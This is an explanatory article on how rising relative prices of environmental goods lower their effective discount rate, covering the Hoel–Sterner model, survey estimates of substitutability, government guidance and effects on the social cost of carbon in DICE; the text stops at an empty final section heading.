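# Rising relative prices of environmental goods and their effect on discounting

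## Why environmental goods can have a lower discount rate than money

Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that occur at different dates. The further in the future a sum of money is, the less it counts today, and the discount rate sets how fast its weight falls. The rate matters a great deal in the economics of climate change, where most of the harm from today's emissions comes decades or centuries later. Environmental goods are benefits from nature that people value but mostly cannot buy, such as clean air, biodiversity and a stable climate. If the economy grows while nature does not, each unit of nature becomes worth more in terms of ordinary goods. This yearly rise in value, called the relative price effect, counteracts discounting and can cancel it.

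*Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006; published in *Climatic Change* in 2007) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. The idea goes back to Edmond Malinvaud, who showed in 1953 that each good in a growing economy can have its own rate of interest, and John Krutilla, who argued in 1967 that technical progress would keep making manufactured goods more plentiful but could not make more wilderness.

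### Present value and the Ramsey rule

At a real interest rate of 6 percent, 100 units of money become 106 after a year, so a cost of 106 units next year is equivalent to a cost of 100 today. Over a century, as *In defence of sensible economics* points out, the same capital multiplies more than 300 times. A cost V incurred t years from now therefore has a present value of V/(1 + r)^t. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the value today of one extra unit of ordinary future consumption falls. At 5 percent, $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of 76 cents.

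Most economists who argue about the right r for climate policy start from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Pure time preference, δ, gives less weight to future well-being only because it comes later. The other term, ηg, reflects growing wealth, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

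The Stern Review of 2006, a report for the British government on the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent a year, that gave a discount rate of 1.4 percent. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) count this low rate among the main reasons for the review's high damage figures. Critics such as William Nordhaus objected that the rate did not match market interest rates. Stern defended a δ near zero on ethical grounds, because he saw no reason to count future people for less, apart from the risk that they might never exist.

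### The premises

Hoel and Sterner set that dispute aside and ask what growth consists of. Communication and computing have grown very quickly while using few natural resources. Solitary access to unspoiled nature has not grown this way, and the supply of clean water may not have either. They therefore start by assuming that ordinary consumption grows faster than the supply of environmental goods (g_C > g_E). This can hold even if the supply of environmental goods is constant or growing.

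A lower discount rate for environmental goods also requires that they be imperfect substitutes for ordinary goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people accept ordinary goods in place of environmental ones. If people could buy environmental quality in a shop, a 1 percent rise in its price relative to other goods would reduce purchases of it by σ percent relative to purchases of other goods. The goods are poor substitutes if σ is below 1 and perfect substitutes if it is infinite. With perfect substitutes, a dollar of extra consumption always makes up for a dollar of environmental damage, however rich people are and however little nature remains. Sterner and Persson found that the main climate-economy models of the time, including those of Stern's critics, were built on perfect substitution.

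Economists value an environmental good by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up in ordinary goods to have it. They can only observe willingness to pay at today's scarcity, but people in 2120 will value what they lose according to how scarce it is then. Sterner and Persson illustrate this with food. If the world lost 1 percent of its farm output, multiplying that loss by farming's share of the economy would give a fair estimate of the cost. If it lost half the harvest, the same method would greatly underestimate the cost, because food prices would soar and the remaining food would take up a growing share of all spending.

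Evidence could overturn the assumption that environmental goods grow more slowly than consumption, or the assumption that the two are imperfect substitutes. Valuing damage at future scarcity is harder to reject, because it is a matter of consistency. Under the Ramsey rule, an extra dollar is already worth less the richer people are expected to be. An analyst who discounts a loss in 2120 because people will be richer then is inconsistent if they price that loss at today's scarcity.

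If the value of an environmental good, measured in ordinary goods, rises at a yearly rate p, and r is the discount rate for ordinary goods, then a loss t years from now that is worth V₀ at today's values has a present value of V₀(1 + p)^t/(1 + r)^t. Both rates compound, so even over a century, a rising price offsets a discount rate of the same size.

### Deriving the two rates

To find p, Hoel and Sterner let well-being depend on ordinary consumption C and environmental quality E, with a constant elasticity of substitution between them:

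U(C, E) = [(1 − γ)C^(1−1/σ) + γE^(1−1/σ)]^((1−η)σ/(σ−1)) / (1 − η)

The constant γ sets the weight of the environment. If γ is zero, this becomes the one-good utility function behind the Ramsey rule. The value of a unit of environment in ordinary goods is the extra utility from a little more E divided by the extra utility from a little more C. Most of the expression cancels, which leaves:

U_E/U_C = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (C/E)^(1/σ)

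So when consumption rises by 1 percent relative to the environment, the value of the environment rises by 1/σ percent. The ratio C/E grows at the rate g_C − g_E, and therefore:

p = (g_C − g_E)/σ

Subtracting this from the discount rate gives the effective discount rate for an environmental good:

R = r − p

If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, each percentage point by which consumption grows faster than environmental goods adds two percentage points to p, the rate at which the relative price of environmental goods rises. When the two are perfect substitutes, p is zero and environmental goods have the same discount rate as other goods.

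The discount rate for ordinary goods changes too, because the worth of an extra unit of C now depends on how much nature goes with it. Let s be the environment's share in the value of all consumption, the part of their budget that people would spend on it if they could buy it. Zhu, Smulders and de Zeeuw (2019), in *Discounting in the Presence of Scarce Ecosystem Services*, arrange Hoel and Sterner's formula in a way that makes the mechanism visible:

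r = δ + η[(1 − s)g_C + s·g_E] + s·p

The square bracket is the growth of total consumption, including nature. When nature grows more slowly than C, total consumption does too, so people become better off more slowly than the statistics for ordinary goods indicate, and r falls. The last term raises r, because an additional ordinary good is worth less as ordinary goods become more plentiful relative to a fixed amount of nature.

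The corrected r equals the Ramsey rate plus s(1/σ − η)(g_C − g_E). Given g_C > g_E, it is higher than the Ramsey rate when ησ is below 1 and lower when ησ is above 1. When ησ = 1, the two effects cancel and the Ramsey rule holds.

It may seem odd that scarce nature can raise the discount rate, since the argument is supposed to help the environment. But this higher r applies to ordinary goods. For the environmental good, substitution gives:

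R = δ + η[(1 − s)g_C + s·g_E] − (1 − s)p

When g_C exceeds g_E, the bracket is at most g_C and the last term reduces R, so R is below the Ramsey rate for any positive η and any finite σ.

### A worked example

Hoel and Sterner assume that δ = 1 percent, η = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, that consumption grows by 2.5 percent a year, and that the environment stays constant with an initial share s of 10 percent. The Ramsey rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 4.75 percent. Because ησ = 0.75 is less than 1, the corrected r is higher, starting at about 4.9 percent. Subtracting the relative price effect of 2.5/0.5 = 5 percent gives an initial R of about −0.1 percent, so a loss of nature next year counts very slightly more than the same loss now.

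Both rates rise over time, r towards 6 percent and R towards 1 percent. Meanwhile, the price of the environment rises faster than consumption, so the environment's share of total value grows from 10 percent to 50 percent after 90 years and 90 percent after 180, even though its physical quantity stays constant.

With σ = 1, the share stays at 10 percent, r is constant at about 4.6 percent, p is 2.5 percent and R is about 2.1 percent. Doubling the elasticity of substitution, with nothing else changed, thus moves the starting value of R by more than two percentage points.

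To compare cases in which the discount rate changes over time, Hoel and Sterner compounded each path of rates over 100 years and found the constant rate that gives the same result. The table compares the resulting R with the Ramsey rate, both in percent, for δ = 1 percent, g_C = 2.5 percent, g_E = 0 and an initial share of 10 percent.

| η | Ramsey rate | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 1.5 |
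|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −1.65 | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 3.50 | −0.76 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.94 |

With these growth rates, p depends only on σ. It is 5 percent at σ = 0.5, 2.5 percent at σ = 1 and 1.67 percent at σ = 1.5. Adding p to R gives the corrected r, which is 5.12 percent in the main example. The same figures appear in *The role of relative prices in discounting* (Sterner, 2009), a set of lecture slides that postdates the journal publication.

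Take a loss of nature a century from now that would be worth $100 at today's values, and compound once a year. At the Ramsey rate of 4.75 percent its present value is 97 cents. At the century-equivalent R of 0.12 percent it is $88.70, some ninety times as much. (Continuous compounding would lower the 97 cents to 87 and leave the other figure almost unchanged.)

Easy substitution shrinks the correction a good deal, but σ must be far above 1.5 to make it negligible over a century. In Hoel and Sterner's table, when σ and η are both 1.5, R is still 1.8 percentage points below the Ramsey rate, and the same loss has a present value of about $5.50. These results don't support their remark that a σ above 1 would mean "we need hardly worry about the environment".

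In the main example, faster growth in ordinary consumption lowers R, even though it always raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule. This happens because ησ is below 1, so faster growth adds more to the growth rate of nature's relative price than to the discount rate. If g_C were 3.5 percent instead of 2.5, R would start at about −0.6 percent. People often answer environmental worries by saying that our descendants will be much richer, but in this case that is a reason to protect nature more.

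In the very long run, if σ is below 1 and the growth gap persists, the environment's share approaches 100 percent and R approaches δ + ηg_E, which does not depend on ordinary growth. With δ = 1 percent and η = 1.5, R is zero if the environment shrinks by 0.67 percent a year, so a given environmental loss counts the same whether it occurs in 200 years or 500. Faster decline makes R negative. The economist Geoffrey Heal likewise concluded that the rate on environmental services may be negative "even with a positive pure rate of time preference", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Simple sense about discount rates* (2008) reprints.

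None of this requires a low δ. The example uses 1 percent, ten times Stern's figure, and Hoel and Sterner say that their points hold whether δ is positive or zero. δ does not appear in p. It enters the Ramsey rate and R one for one, so the difference between them is the same whatever its value. With δ = 3 percent, R would be higher, starting near 1.9 percent in the main example, but the Ramsey rate would also be higher, at 6.75 percent. Sterner and Persson emphasized that the effect does not depend on a low δ when they added it to Nordhaus's climate model and kept his high δ.

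### Raise the price or lower the rate, but not both

An analyst can account for the growing value of nature in either of two ways. One method raises the money value of the environmental loss by p for every year until the loss occurs, then discounts it at r, the rate for ordinary goods. The other, dual discounting, keeps today's value and discounts the environmental good at the lower rate R, while ordinary goods keep r. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2024) credits the equivalence of the two methods to *Discounting and environmental quality* (Weikard and Zhu, 2005). When σ is constant, the gap between the two discount rates is exactly (g_C − g_E)/σ, which is p.

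In the main example, a $100 loss that gains 5 percent in value each year reaches about $13,150 after a century, and discounting that at 5.12 percent gives a present value of $89. Discounting the original $100 at 0.12 percent gives the same answer, apart from a difference of some cents due to yearly compounding. An analyst who raised the loss to $13,150 and then discounted it at 0.12 percent would get more than $11,600, because they would have counted the rise in value twice.

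Using the two-good formula for r and then subtracting p is not double counting, a worry discussed in Sterner's slides. The corrected r tracks how the value of one more ordinary good changes over time, while p tracks how many ordinary goods a unit of nature is worth. Drupp and colleagues call the correction to r unnecessary once prices include the effect, but in Hoel and Sterner's model that is true only when ησ = 1 or the environment's share is negligible. In the main example, someone who raised prices by 5 percent but kept the plain Ramsey rate of 4.75 percent would value the loss at $127 instead of $89.

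The choice between the methods is otherwise practical. Raising prices suits a cost-benefit analysis that already states everything in money. Drupp and colleagues note that separate rates also work where nobody has put a money value on the damage, as in assessments that count physical impacts. The theory also gives a reason for a separate environmental rate. *Dual-rate discounting in dynamic economic-environmental modeling* (2003) proposed a "much lower" rate for environmental investments as a way around difficulties in climate modelling. In Hoel and Sterner's model, the rate follows from preferences and scarcity rather than from special treatment of the environment, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute σ or the growth rates. The same is true of the similar model in *Ecological Intuition versus Economic “Reason”* (Guéant, Guesnerie and Lasry, 2012), which defines an "ecological discount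 rate" for a good of limited quality.

### If scarce nature slows growth

Hoel and Sterner take the growth rates as given, with ordinary consumption growing by 2.5 percent a year for centuries while the environment does not grow at all. This is open to dispute because production may depend on nature. Farms need pollinators, for example, and factories need clean water. If so, a lack of environmental growth may slow the economy, which could close the gap between the two growth rates and weaken the price effect.

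Zhu and colleagues built a model in which technical progress raises output by 2 percent a year, while ecosystem services grow by only 0.1 percent. People enjoy these services directly and producers use them as an input, with a separate elasticity of substitution for each role. With δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1.45, the discount rate r starts at 3 percent. If substitution is easy in both roles, r stays close to 3 percent. If it is easy for producers but not for consumers (σ = 0.86 for consumers), growth continues and r falls very slowly towards 2.5 percent. The published estimates they cite suggest that substitution is not easy for producers. In that case, consumption growth eventually falls to 0.1 percent, r falls to about 0.25 percent, and the relative price effect almost disappears.

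They conclude that the role of nature in production matters more than the price effect. Their simulations support this for r, the discount rate on ordinary goods. But the relevant rate for a loss of nature is R, which equals δ + ηg_E in both of the last two cases. Where growth continues, their figures imply a p of (2.0 − 0.1)/0.86, or 2.2 percent a year, which lowers the long-run r of 2.5 percent to an R of about 0.25 percent. Where growth stalls, p is zero, so R equals r, which is also about 0.25 percent.

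The objection therefore refutes the claim that the relative price of environmental goods rises permanently, but it does not support discounting environmental losses at 3 percent forever. Its main effect is to lower the discount rate for distant losses of ordinary income as well, because when nature limits economic growth, the people who bear those losses will not be much richer than we are. How soon this happens depends on the starting conditions, and the simulated paths span centuries. Zhu and colleagues also assume that ecosystem services grow by a fixed 0.1 percent a year. A fuller model would let this rate vary with the damage that production does to nature, which they leave to later research.

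## How far other goods can replace nature

The relative price effect depends heavily on σ, and the first modellers had to guess its value. Hoel and Sterner used 0.5 in their main example, as did Sterner and Persson, and other early models used values up to 1. Without market prices to work from, later researchers inferred σ from surveys. Most of their estimates are above 1, which suggests that nature is easier to replace than the early modellers assumed and that p is smaller.

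### Inferring substitution from income

People cannot choose how clean the local air is. When someone's income rises by 1 percent, their ordinary consumption C can rise by 1 percent, but their environmental quality E stays the same. In Hoel and Sterner's model, this person's willingness to pay then rises by 1/σ percent. Economists call that percentage the income elasticity of willingness to pay, ξ:

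ξ = 1/σ

The formula for the relative price effect then becomes:

p = ξ(g_C − g_E)

If other goods replace clean air easily, rich people have little reason to pay much more for it than poor people do, and ξ is low. If ξ is above 1, σ is below 1, and people would devote a growing share of their income to nature as they got richer.

Most of the evidence on ξ comes from contingent valuation. In these surveys, researchers describe an environmental improvement, such as a cleaner lake, and ask people how much they would pay for it. They can then compare the answers of richer and poorer respondents.

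The first estimate of p by this route came from *Ramsey discounting of ecosystem services* (Baumgärtner, Klein and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015). It used a ξ of 0.38 from an earlier review of 46 surveys on biodiversity. It found that, worldwide, ordinary consumption per person grew by 1.88 percent a year between 1980 and 2009, while environmental goods declined by 0.52 percent a year. These figures give a p of 0.9 percent, with a standard error of about 0.3. Country estimates ranged from 0.6 percent in Brazil to 2.1 percent in India, where the economy grew fastest.

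The 0.52 percent decline is a rough figure. Good data exist for crops, livestock and fish, whose output per person is growing, but hardly any exist for the services that are disappearing. The team used the number of beehives as a proxy for pollination and road density as a proxy for the loss of connected landscapes. It concluded that it had probably underestimated p.

*Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* (Drupp 2016) collects 18 valuation studies. Their ξ ranges from 0.14 to 1.16, with a mean of 0.43, which corresponds to a σ of about 2.3. All but two imply a σ above 1. The table shows seven of the 18 studies, with the p that each would give at the growth rates of Baumgärtner and colleagues.

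| Good valued | Place | ξ | σ | p (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water quality | Costa Rica | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Air quality | China | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Survival of predators | Sweden | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Biodiversity | World | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Water quality | Latvia | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Biodiversity | Asia and Oceania | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Air quality | Italy | 1.16 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

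These estimates imply a much smaller effect. With a ξ of 0.43, the $100 loss in Hoel and Sterner's main example would grow to about $290 in a century instead of $13,150.

### An amount that people will not trade

Contingent valuation surveys mostly cover small changes while nature is still fairly plentiful, so a high σ estimated today may be a poor guide to how well other goods could replace nature if there were much less of it. For example, someone who would accept money for a slightly dirtier lake would not sell their last drinkable water at any price.

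To represent this, Drupp added a subsistence requirement, Ē, which is an amount of an environmental good that people will not trade for any quantity of other goods. He had in mind mainly water, food, air and the conditions that keep people alive. People will trade only the amount above Ē, so E − Ē replaces E in the utility function, and the value of a unit of environment becomes proportional to [C/(E − Ē)]^ξ.

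When E shrinks and Ē stays fixed, the tradable amount shrinks faster than E does. If E is 100 and Ē is 15, for example, a loss of 1 unit is 1 percent of the total but almost 1.2 percent of the 85 units above the requirement. In general, E − Ē grows at the rate g_E·E/(E − Ē), and therefore:

p = ξ[g_C − g_E·E/(E − Ē)]

The link between ξ and σ no longer holds here, because σ now varies with the amount of nature left. But ξ is still the income elasticity of willingness to pay, so survey estimates of it can be used directly in the formula.

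Drupp used the growth rates of 1.88 and −0.52 percent and set the requirement Ē at 15 percent of today's level of environmental goods. The bracket then starts at 1.88 + 0.52/0.85, or about 2.5 percent, and with his mean ξ, p is about 1.1 percent. After 300 years, environmental goods have fallen to 21 percent of today's level, close to the requirement, and p has risen to 1.6 percent. Over the same period, σ falls from 2 to 0.66, passing 1 after 255 years. At this pace, E would reach Ē after about 363 years, and p grows without bound as E approaches that level.

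Drupp had no data behind the 15 percent and said so. The results for other values show how much depends on it in the long run (p in percent a year):

| Ē as a share of today's level | Now | After 150 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 percent | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 15 percent | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| 20 percent | 1.09 | 1.21 | 5.88 |

Including a requirement makes little difference over the first century. On Drupp's figures, a requirement of 15 percent makes a unit of nature only about 6 percent more valuable after 100 years than it would be without one, though the difference is about 60 percent after 300 years. A modest requirement also does not justify the σ of 0.5 in the early models, which gives a p of 4.8 percent at these growth rates. Ē would have to be about 43 percent of today's level for p to reach 4.8 percent within 150 years.

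The unbounded rise also depends on nature declining at a fixed rate, with nobody responding as it becomes far more valuable. If governments kept nature well above Ē, the requirement would barely affect p.

### The largest set of estimates

The most extensive evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Drupp and colleagues, which statistically pools earlier surveys. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Environmental and Resource Economics* in November 2025. They screened more than 2,000 articles for contingent valuation studies published since 2000 and found 396 studies that reported both average income and average willingness to pay. These gave 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries.

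They estimated how willingness to pay rises with income across the pairs, controlling for factors such as the type of environmental good, how the survey question was asked and whether people would pay once or every year. This gives a ξ of 0.59, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.72, which corresponds to a σ of 1.7. Without most of these controls, ξ is 0.38.

For g_E they averaged five indicators between 1993 and 2016:

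| Indicator | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| Forest area | −0.11 |
| Air quality | −0.16 |
| Red List Index (extinction risk) | −0.42 |
| Warming left before 2°C | −1.50 |
| Living Planet Index (animal populations) | −2.84 |

The average is −1.01 percent. Income per person grew by 1.82 percent over the same period, so the gap is 2.83 percentage points and p is about 1.7 percent a year.

This figure is less certain than the published confidence interval suggests. The interval for p is 1.40 to 1.92 percent, but the formula behind it treats a relative error as an absolute one. The standard calculation gives roughly 1.2 to 2.1 percent. The estimate also depends on the choice of indicators. The team acknowledge that a small share of species drives the steep fall in the Living Planet Index, and leaving that index out would lower p to about 1.4 percent. Estimates for single countries can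 be much higher. Heckenhahn and Drupp found a rise of more than 4 percent a year for Germany in recent decades.

Drupp and colleagues applied their method to the World Bank's accounts of national wealth, which include non-timber forest services such as recreation and habitat. The Bank assumes that the value of these services per hectare stays constant for 100 years, and discounts it at 4 percent. Drupp and colleagues estimated a p of 1.27 percent for forests, lower than for environmental goods in general because forest area is shrinking slowly. Including this p raises the present value of the services by 40 percent, with a range of 20 to 65 percent. With a σ of 0.5, the increase would have been about 280 percent.

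### How far to trust the surveys

The economist Felix Schläpfer argues that contingent valuation underestimates ξ. Respondents who are unsure what a cleaner lake is worth to them may anchor on amounts suggested by the question, which would make the answers of rich and poor people similar. Evidence from sources other than surveys fits this view. Schläpfer and Nick Hanley studied voting on landscape protection in Switzerland and found a ξ of at least 1. Martini and Tiezzi's estimate of 1.16 for air quality in Italy is also based on what people did rather than what they said they would pay. Surveys on air quality in Sweden, Bulgaria and China gave values of only 0.20 to 0.32.

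Drupp and colleagues reply that nobody has clearly tested the anchoring explanation. They also point to experiments in which estimates of substitution differed little whether or not people had real money at stake. This addresses the concern that people answer carelessly when they don't have to pay, but not the concern about anchoring. Two studies of behaviour are too few to overturn several hundred surveys, especially as they cover different goods in different countries. If Schläpfer is right, though, the true p is higher than the surveys imply, so his objection is no reason to leave the effect out.

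A more basic difficulty is that the surveys compare richer and poorer people, while p describes what happens to a society as it gets richer. A country whose income doubles may not value nature the way a country that is already twice as rich does now. Researchers have repeated some surveys on the same population and found that average willingness to pay was fairly stable for up to five years but not for longer, though they did not design these surveys to measure the effect of income. In the meta-analysis, ξ was 0.65 for data gathered up to 2010 and 0.55 for later data. The difference is within the margin of error, but both figures come from comparing different places.

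ξ may rise with income. It was 1.91 among the richest quarter of the observations and 0.67 among the poorest quarter. If ξ also rises with income over time, p will increase as the world grows richer. But the evidence is weak. The estimate for the richest quarter has a large standard error, and ξ is almost the same in the richer and poorer halves of the data (0.71 and 0.68).

Even a perfect measure of ξ would support only part of the estimate. Growth in income contributes 0.59 × 1.82, or about 1.1 points, to the p of 1.7 percent. The other 0.6 points come from the decline of nature and depend on the assumption that a 1 percent fall in E raises the value of E as much as a 1 percent rise in C does. The utility function implies this, but the surveys do not establish it. Direct evidence is mixed, since people pay less for forests where there is more forest in some reviews, as the theory predicts,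 and more in others.

Sterner and Persson raised another problem when they defended their σ of 0.5. Environmental goods differ in how easily other goods can replace them. Those that are hardest to replace rise in value fastest and make up a growing share of their total value, so using an average ξ understates how much the total rises. Suppose two goods have equal value today, one with a ξ of 0.14 and the other with a ξ of 1.16, the extremes among Drupp's 18 studies. If consumption outgrows both by 2.4 percentage points a year, a unit of the first becomes 1.4 times as valuable over a century and a unit of the second almost 16 times. Together they become about 8.5 times as valuable, but a calculation using their average ξ of 0.65 gives only 4.7 times.

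Drupp suggests that the subsistence requirement largely addresses this concern, because it makes nature harder to replace as it becomes scarce. But in his simulation, σ takes 255 years to fall below 1, while the shift towards the hardest-to-replace goods is already large after a century. Estimating ξ separately for each kind of good would help more. The meta-analysis does this, and its estimates range from 0.43 for water purification to 0.87 for spiritual and religious values. However, 341 of its 735 observations concern the beauty of nature and only 3 concern pollination, so the surveys provide very little data on the services that would be hardest to replace. The surveys also mostly value small local projects, and people who can drive to another lake when one is polluted could not do so if all lakes were polluted.

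The survey evidence therefore supports a p of 1 to 2 percent a year for environmental goods on average. This is well below the 5 percent in Hoel and Sterner's main example, but most of the evidence's known weaknesses suggest the range is too low for the most important goods.

### Official guidance

Few governments allow for rising relative prices when they assess projects. The Netherlands does, and by default it raises the value of all ecosystem services by 1 percent a year, a rate it took from the estimate by Baumgärtner and colleagues. Officials may depart from the default if a service is growing at a different rate or if nothing can replace it. The meta-analysis would support a higher default, but the Dutch rate was still 1 percent in late 2025, according to Drupp and colleagues.

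Britain makes a similar allowance for health. Its guidance discounts health benefits at a rate 2 percentage points below the usual one, partly because officials expect willingness to pay for health to grow in line with income, which amounts to a ξ of 1. Drupp and colleagues note a separate argument for the lower rate in their preprint. British officials measure health in quality-adjusted life years, and if these are units of well-being rather than money, they should be discounted only for pure time preference. The environment department used to raise its estimates of the health damage from pollution by 2 percent a year, on the same assumption about willingness to pay.

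In a 2024 *Science* paper, *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, Drupp, Hänsel and 14 other economists, including Sterner and Heal, called for wider use of such adjustments. They proposed that cost-benefit analyses account for the growing value of ecosystem services as they become scarcer.

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing the costs and benefits of rules. The revision replaced discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a rate of 2 percent. Three months later OMB issued *Guidance for Assessing Changes in Environmental and Ecosystem Services in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2024), the first general federal guide on the subject according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2024).

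In early 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 with "all accompanying appendices, guidelines, and documents" and to reinstate the 2003 version (quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). OMB did so in February (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In April OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes, and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The order on Circular A-4 does not name the ecosystem guidance, but its wording may be broad enough to cover it.

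The return to higher discount rates also reduces the effect of relative prices. With a p of 1.66 percent, the present value of a century of constant environmental services rises by 97 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, by about 74 percent at 3 percent, and by only about 31 percent at 7 percent.

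## What rising relative prices do to the social cost of carbon

The adjustments in official guidance take the growth rate of nature as given. But climate policy changes that rate, because future warming affects how much nature is left. Economists therefore study how p affects climate policy by including it in models that calculate growth, warming and emission cuts together. The results depend heavily on σ, on how much warming harms nature, and on which model economists use for comparison.

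### How DICE values a ton of carbon

The best known of these models is the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), which Nordhaus has developed since the early 1990s. Production emits carbon dioxide, which raises the temperature T, and warming destroys a share of output that grows with T². In the 2016 version, 3°C of warming destroys 2.12 percent of output. People can consume what remains, invest it or spend it on cutting emissions. A solver finds the combination of these three uses that gives the highest total utility over 500 years, discounting later utility at the rate δ.

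To calculate the social cost of carbon, the modeller adds one ton of emissions and converts the resulting loss of utility into ordinary consumption at the date of the emission. The result depends on policy. The 2023 version of DICE, in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, gives $66 a ton for 2020 in its baseline but $50 under the optimal policy, because damage is lower on the optimal path.

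Standard DICE has a single consumption good. Sterner and Persson replaced it with Hoel and Sterner's combination of C and E, and added an equation for nature:

E = E₀/(1 + aT²)

The level of nature, E, stays at its present value, E₀, unless the climate warms, and the constant a sets how much harm warming does. An extra ton of carbon emitted now reduces both output and E in the future. Each lost unit of E is valued at its price at the time of the loss, and that price rises at the rate p.

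### Sterner and Persson's result

Sterner and Persson set σ at 0.5 and the environment's initial share at 10 percent. In the version of DICE they started from, the non-market effects of 2.5°C of warming were a small net benefit. Following the Stern Review, they instead made non-market damage as large as market damage, which doubled total damage from 1.05 to 2.10 percent of output.

They then ran the model twice with this doubled damage and with Nordhaus's high δ, which starts at 3 percent and declines slowly. In one run the non-market damage reduced ordinary consumption, and in the other it reduced E. Because both runs include the doubled damage, it does not explain the difference between them. A third run used Stern's δ of 0.1 percent without a separate environmental good.

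| Run | Carbon dioxide in 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| High δ, one good | over 600 ppm | eventually above 3.5°C |
| High δ, separate environmental good | about 450 ppm | slightly above 2°C, then falling |
| Stern's δ, one good | just under 450 ppm | about 2°C |

With an environmental share of 20 percent instead of 10, emissions reached zero by 2075 and carbon dioxide stood at 400 ppm in 2100.

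In *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, Drupp and Hänsel (2021) repeated the experiment in the 2016 version of DICE, where δ is 1.5 percent and η is 1.45. They kept σ at 0.5 and again made the two kinds of damage equal, each 1.63 percent of output at 3°C of warming. The social cost of carbon is 112 percent higher in 2020 and 365 percent higher in 2100 than in ordinary DICE with the same total damage. Peak warming is 2.63°C instead of 3.44°C.

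In this run p falls from 6.2 percent in 2020 to 3.3 percent in 2100, mainly because consumption growth slows. Nature hardly declines, since the optimal policy protects it. Switching to Stern's δ instead would raise the social cost of carbon by 229 percent in 2020 and 159 percent in 2100. The price effect is thus weaker than the effect of a low δ at first and stronger later, after the price of nature has risen for decades.

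### What standard DICE already contains

One of Sterner and Persson's tests does not fit this account. When they raised σ to 1, relative prices had "virtually no effect at all" and emissions were close to those in the one-good run. They concluded that the effect is weak when substitution is easy. But even at a σ of 1, a growth gap of 2 percentage points makes a unit of nature about seven times as valuable in a century, which should show up in the results.

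It does not show up because ordinary DICE already includes an effect of about that size. Sterner and Persson had described DICE as a model of perfect substitutes, since it adds market and non-market damage dollar for dollar. Drupp and Hänsel point out that DICE then expresses the total as a percentage of output. Suppose a given amount of warming does non-market harm worth 1 percent of output. That harm is worth $1 trillion a year when output is $100 trillion, and $5 trillion a year once output has grown to $500 trillion. With perfect substitutes it would still be worth $1 trillion. In DICE, the value of a fixed environmental loss therefore rises in proportion to income, as it does when ξ and σ are both 1.

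Drupp and Hänsel estimated the σ at which a model with a separate environmental good behaves like standard DICE. They found a σ of about 1.1 for 2020 and 0.9 for 2100, with the implied p falling from 3.6 percent to 1.7 percent. So adding the environmental good explicitly makes the optimal policy stricter than in standard DICE if σ is clearly below 1, and laxer if it is clearly above 1.

*Endogenous preference for non-market goods in carbon abatement decision* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the difference can be. It reports a set of runs that vary σ in Drupp and Hänsel's version of DICE while keeping the damage settings fixed.

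| σ | Social cost of carbon in 2100 ($ per ton) |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 217 |
| 2 | 242 |
| 1.3 | 281 |
| 1 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 1,981 |
| 0.29 | 24,759 |

Standard DICE gives $370 for the same year. Every figure for a σ of 1 or more is lower than that, even though Wang and colleagues assume about 50 percent more total damage at 3°C than standard DICE does. The survey evidence puts σ for environmental goods at around 1.7. If that value is right, the price of nature rises too fast in standard DICE. Relative prices then support a higher carbon price only if the surveys overstate σ for the losses that matter most.

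### Is the result "even Sterner"?

Sterner and Persson called their article *An Even Sterner Review* because their emissions path, despite the high δ, eventually fell below the path with Stern's δ. Yearly emissions are a poor basis for this comparison because the paths cross, and a policy that reaches zero emissions earlier can still emit more in total. Drupp and Hänsel compare peak temperatures instead.

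By that measure, adding relative prices with a σ of 0.5 to their high-damage version of DICE has the same effect as cutting δ from 1.5 to 0.3 percent. This limits warming slightly less than Stern's δ of 0.1 percent does, to 2.63°C rather than 2.52°C.

This comparison understates the price effect because the baseline already includes one. Compared with a version of the model with truly perfect substitutes, a σ of 0.6 has as large an effect as cutting δ from 1.5 to 0.1 percent. With σ at 0.5, peak warming falls further than it does under any positive δ in the perfect-substitutes model. Introducing a second good also changes how much people save. When Drupp and Hänsel corrected for this, the effect was slightly smaller, about the same as cutting δ to zero.

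The phrase "even Sterner" therefore fits the total effect of nature's rising price, but not the effect of adding a separate environmental good to DICE. Both conclusions assume a σ of 0.5. Sterner and Persson also argued that combining rising prices with Stern's own δ would justify a target below 450 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent. The choice of baseline does not refute that argument, but the argument also requires a σ well below 1.

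### Drupp and Hänsel's own estimate

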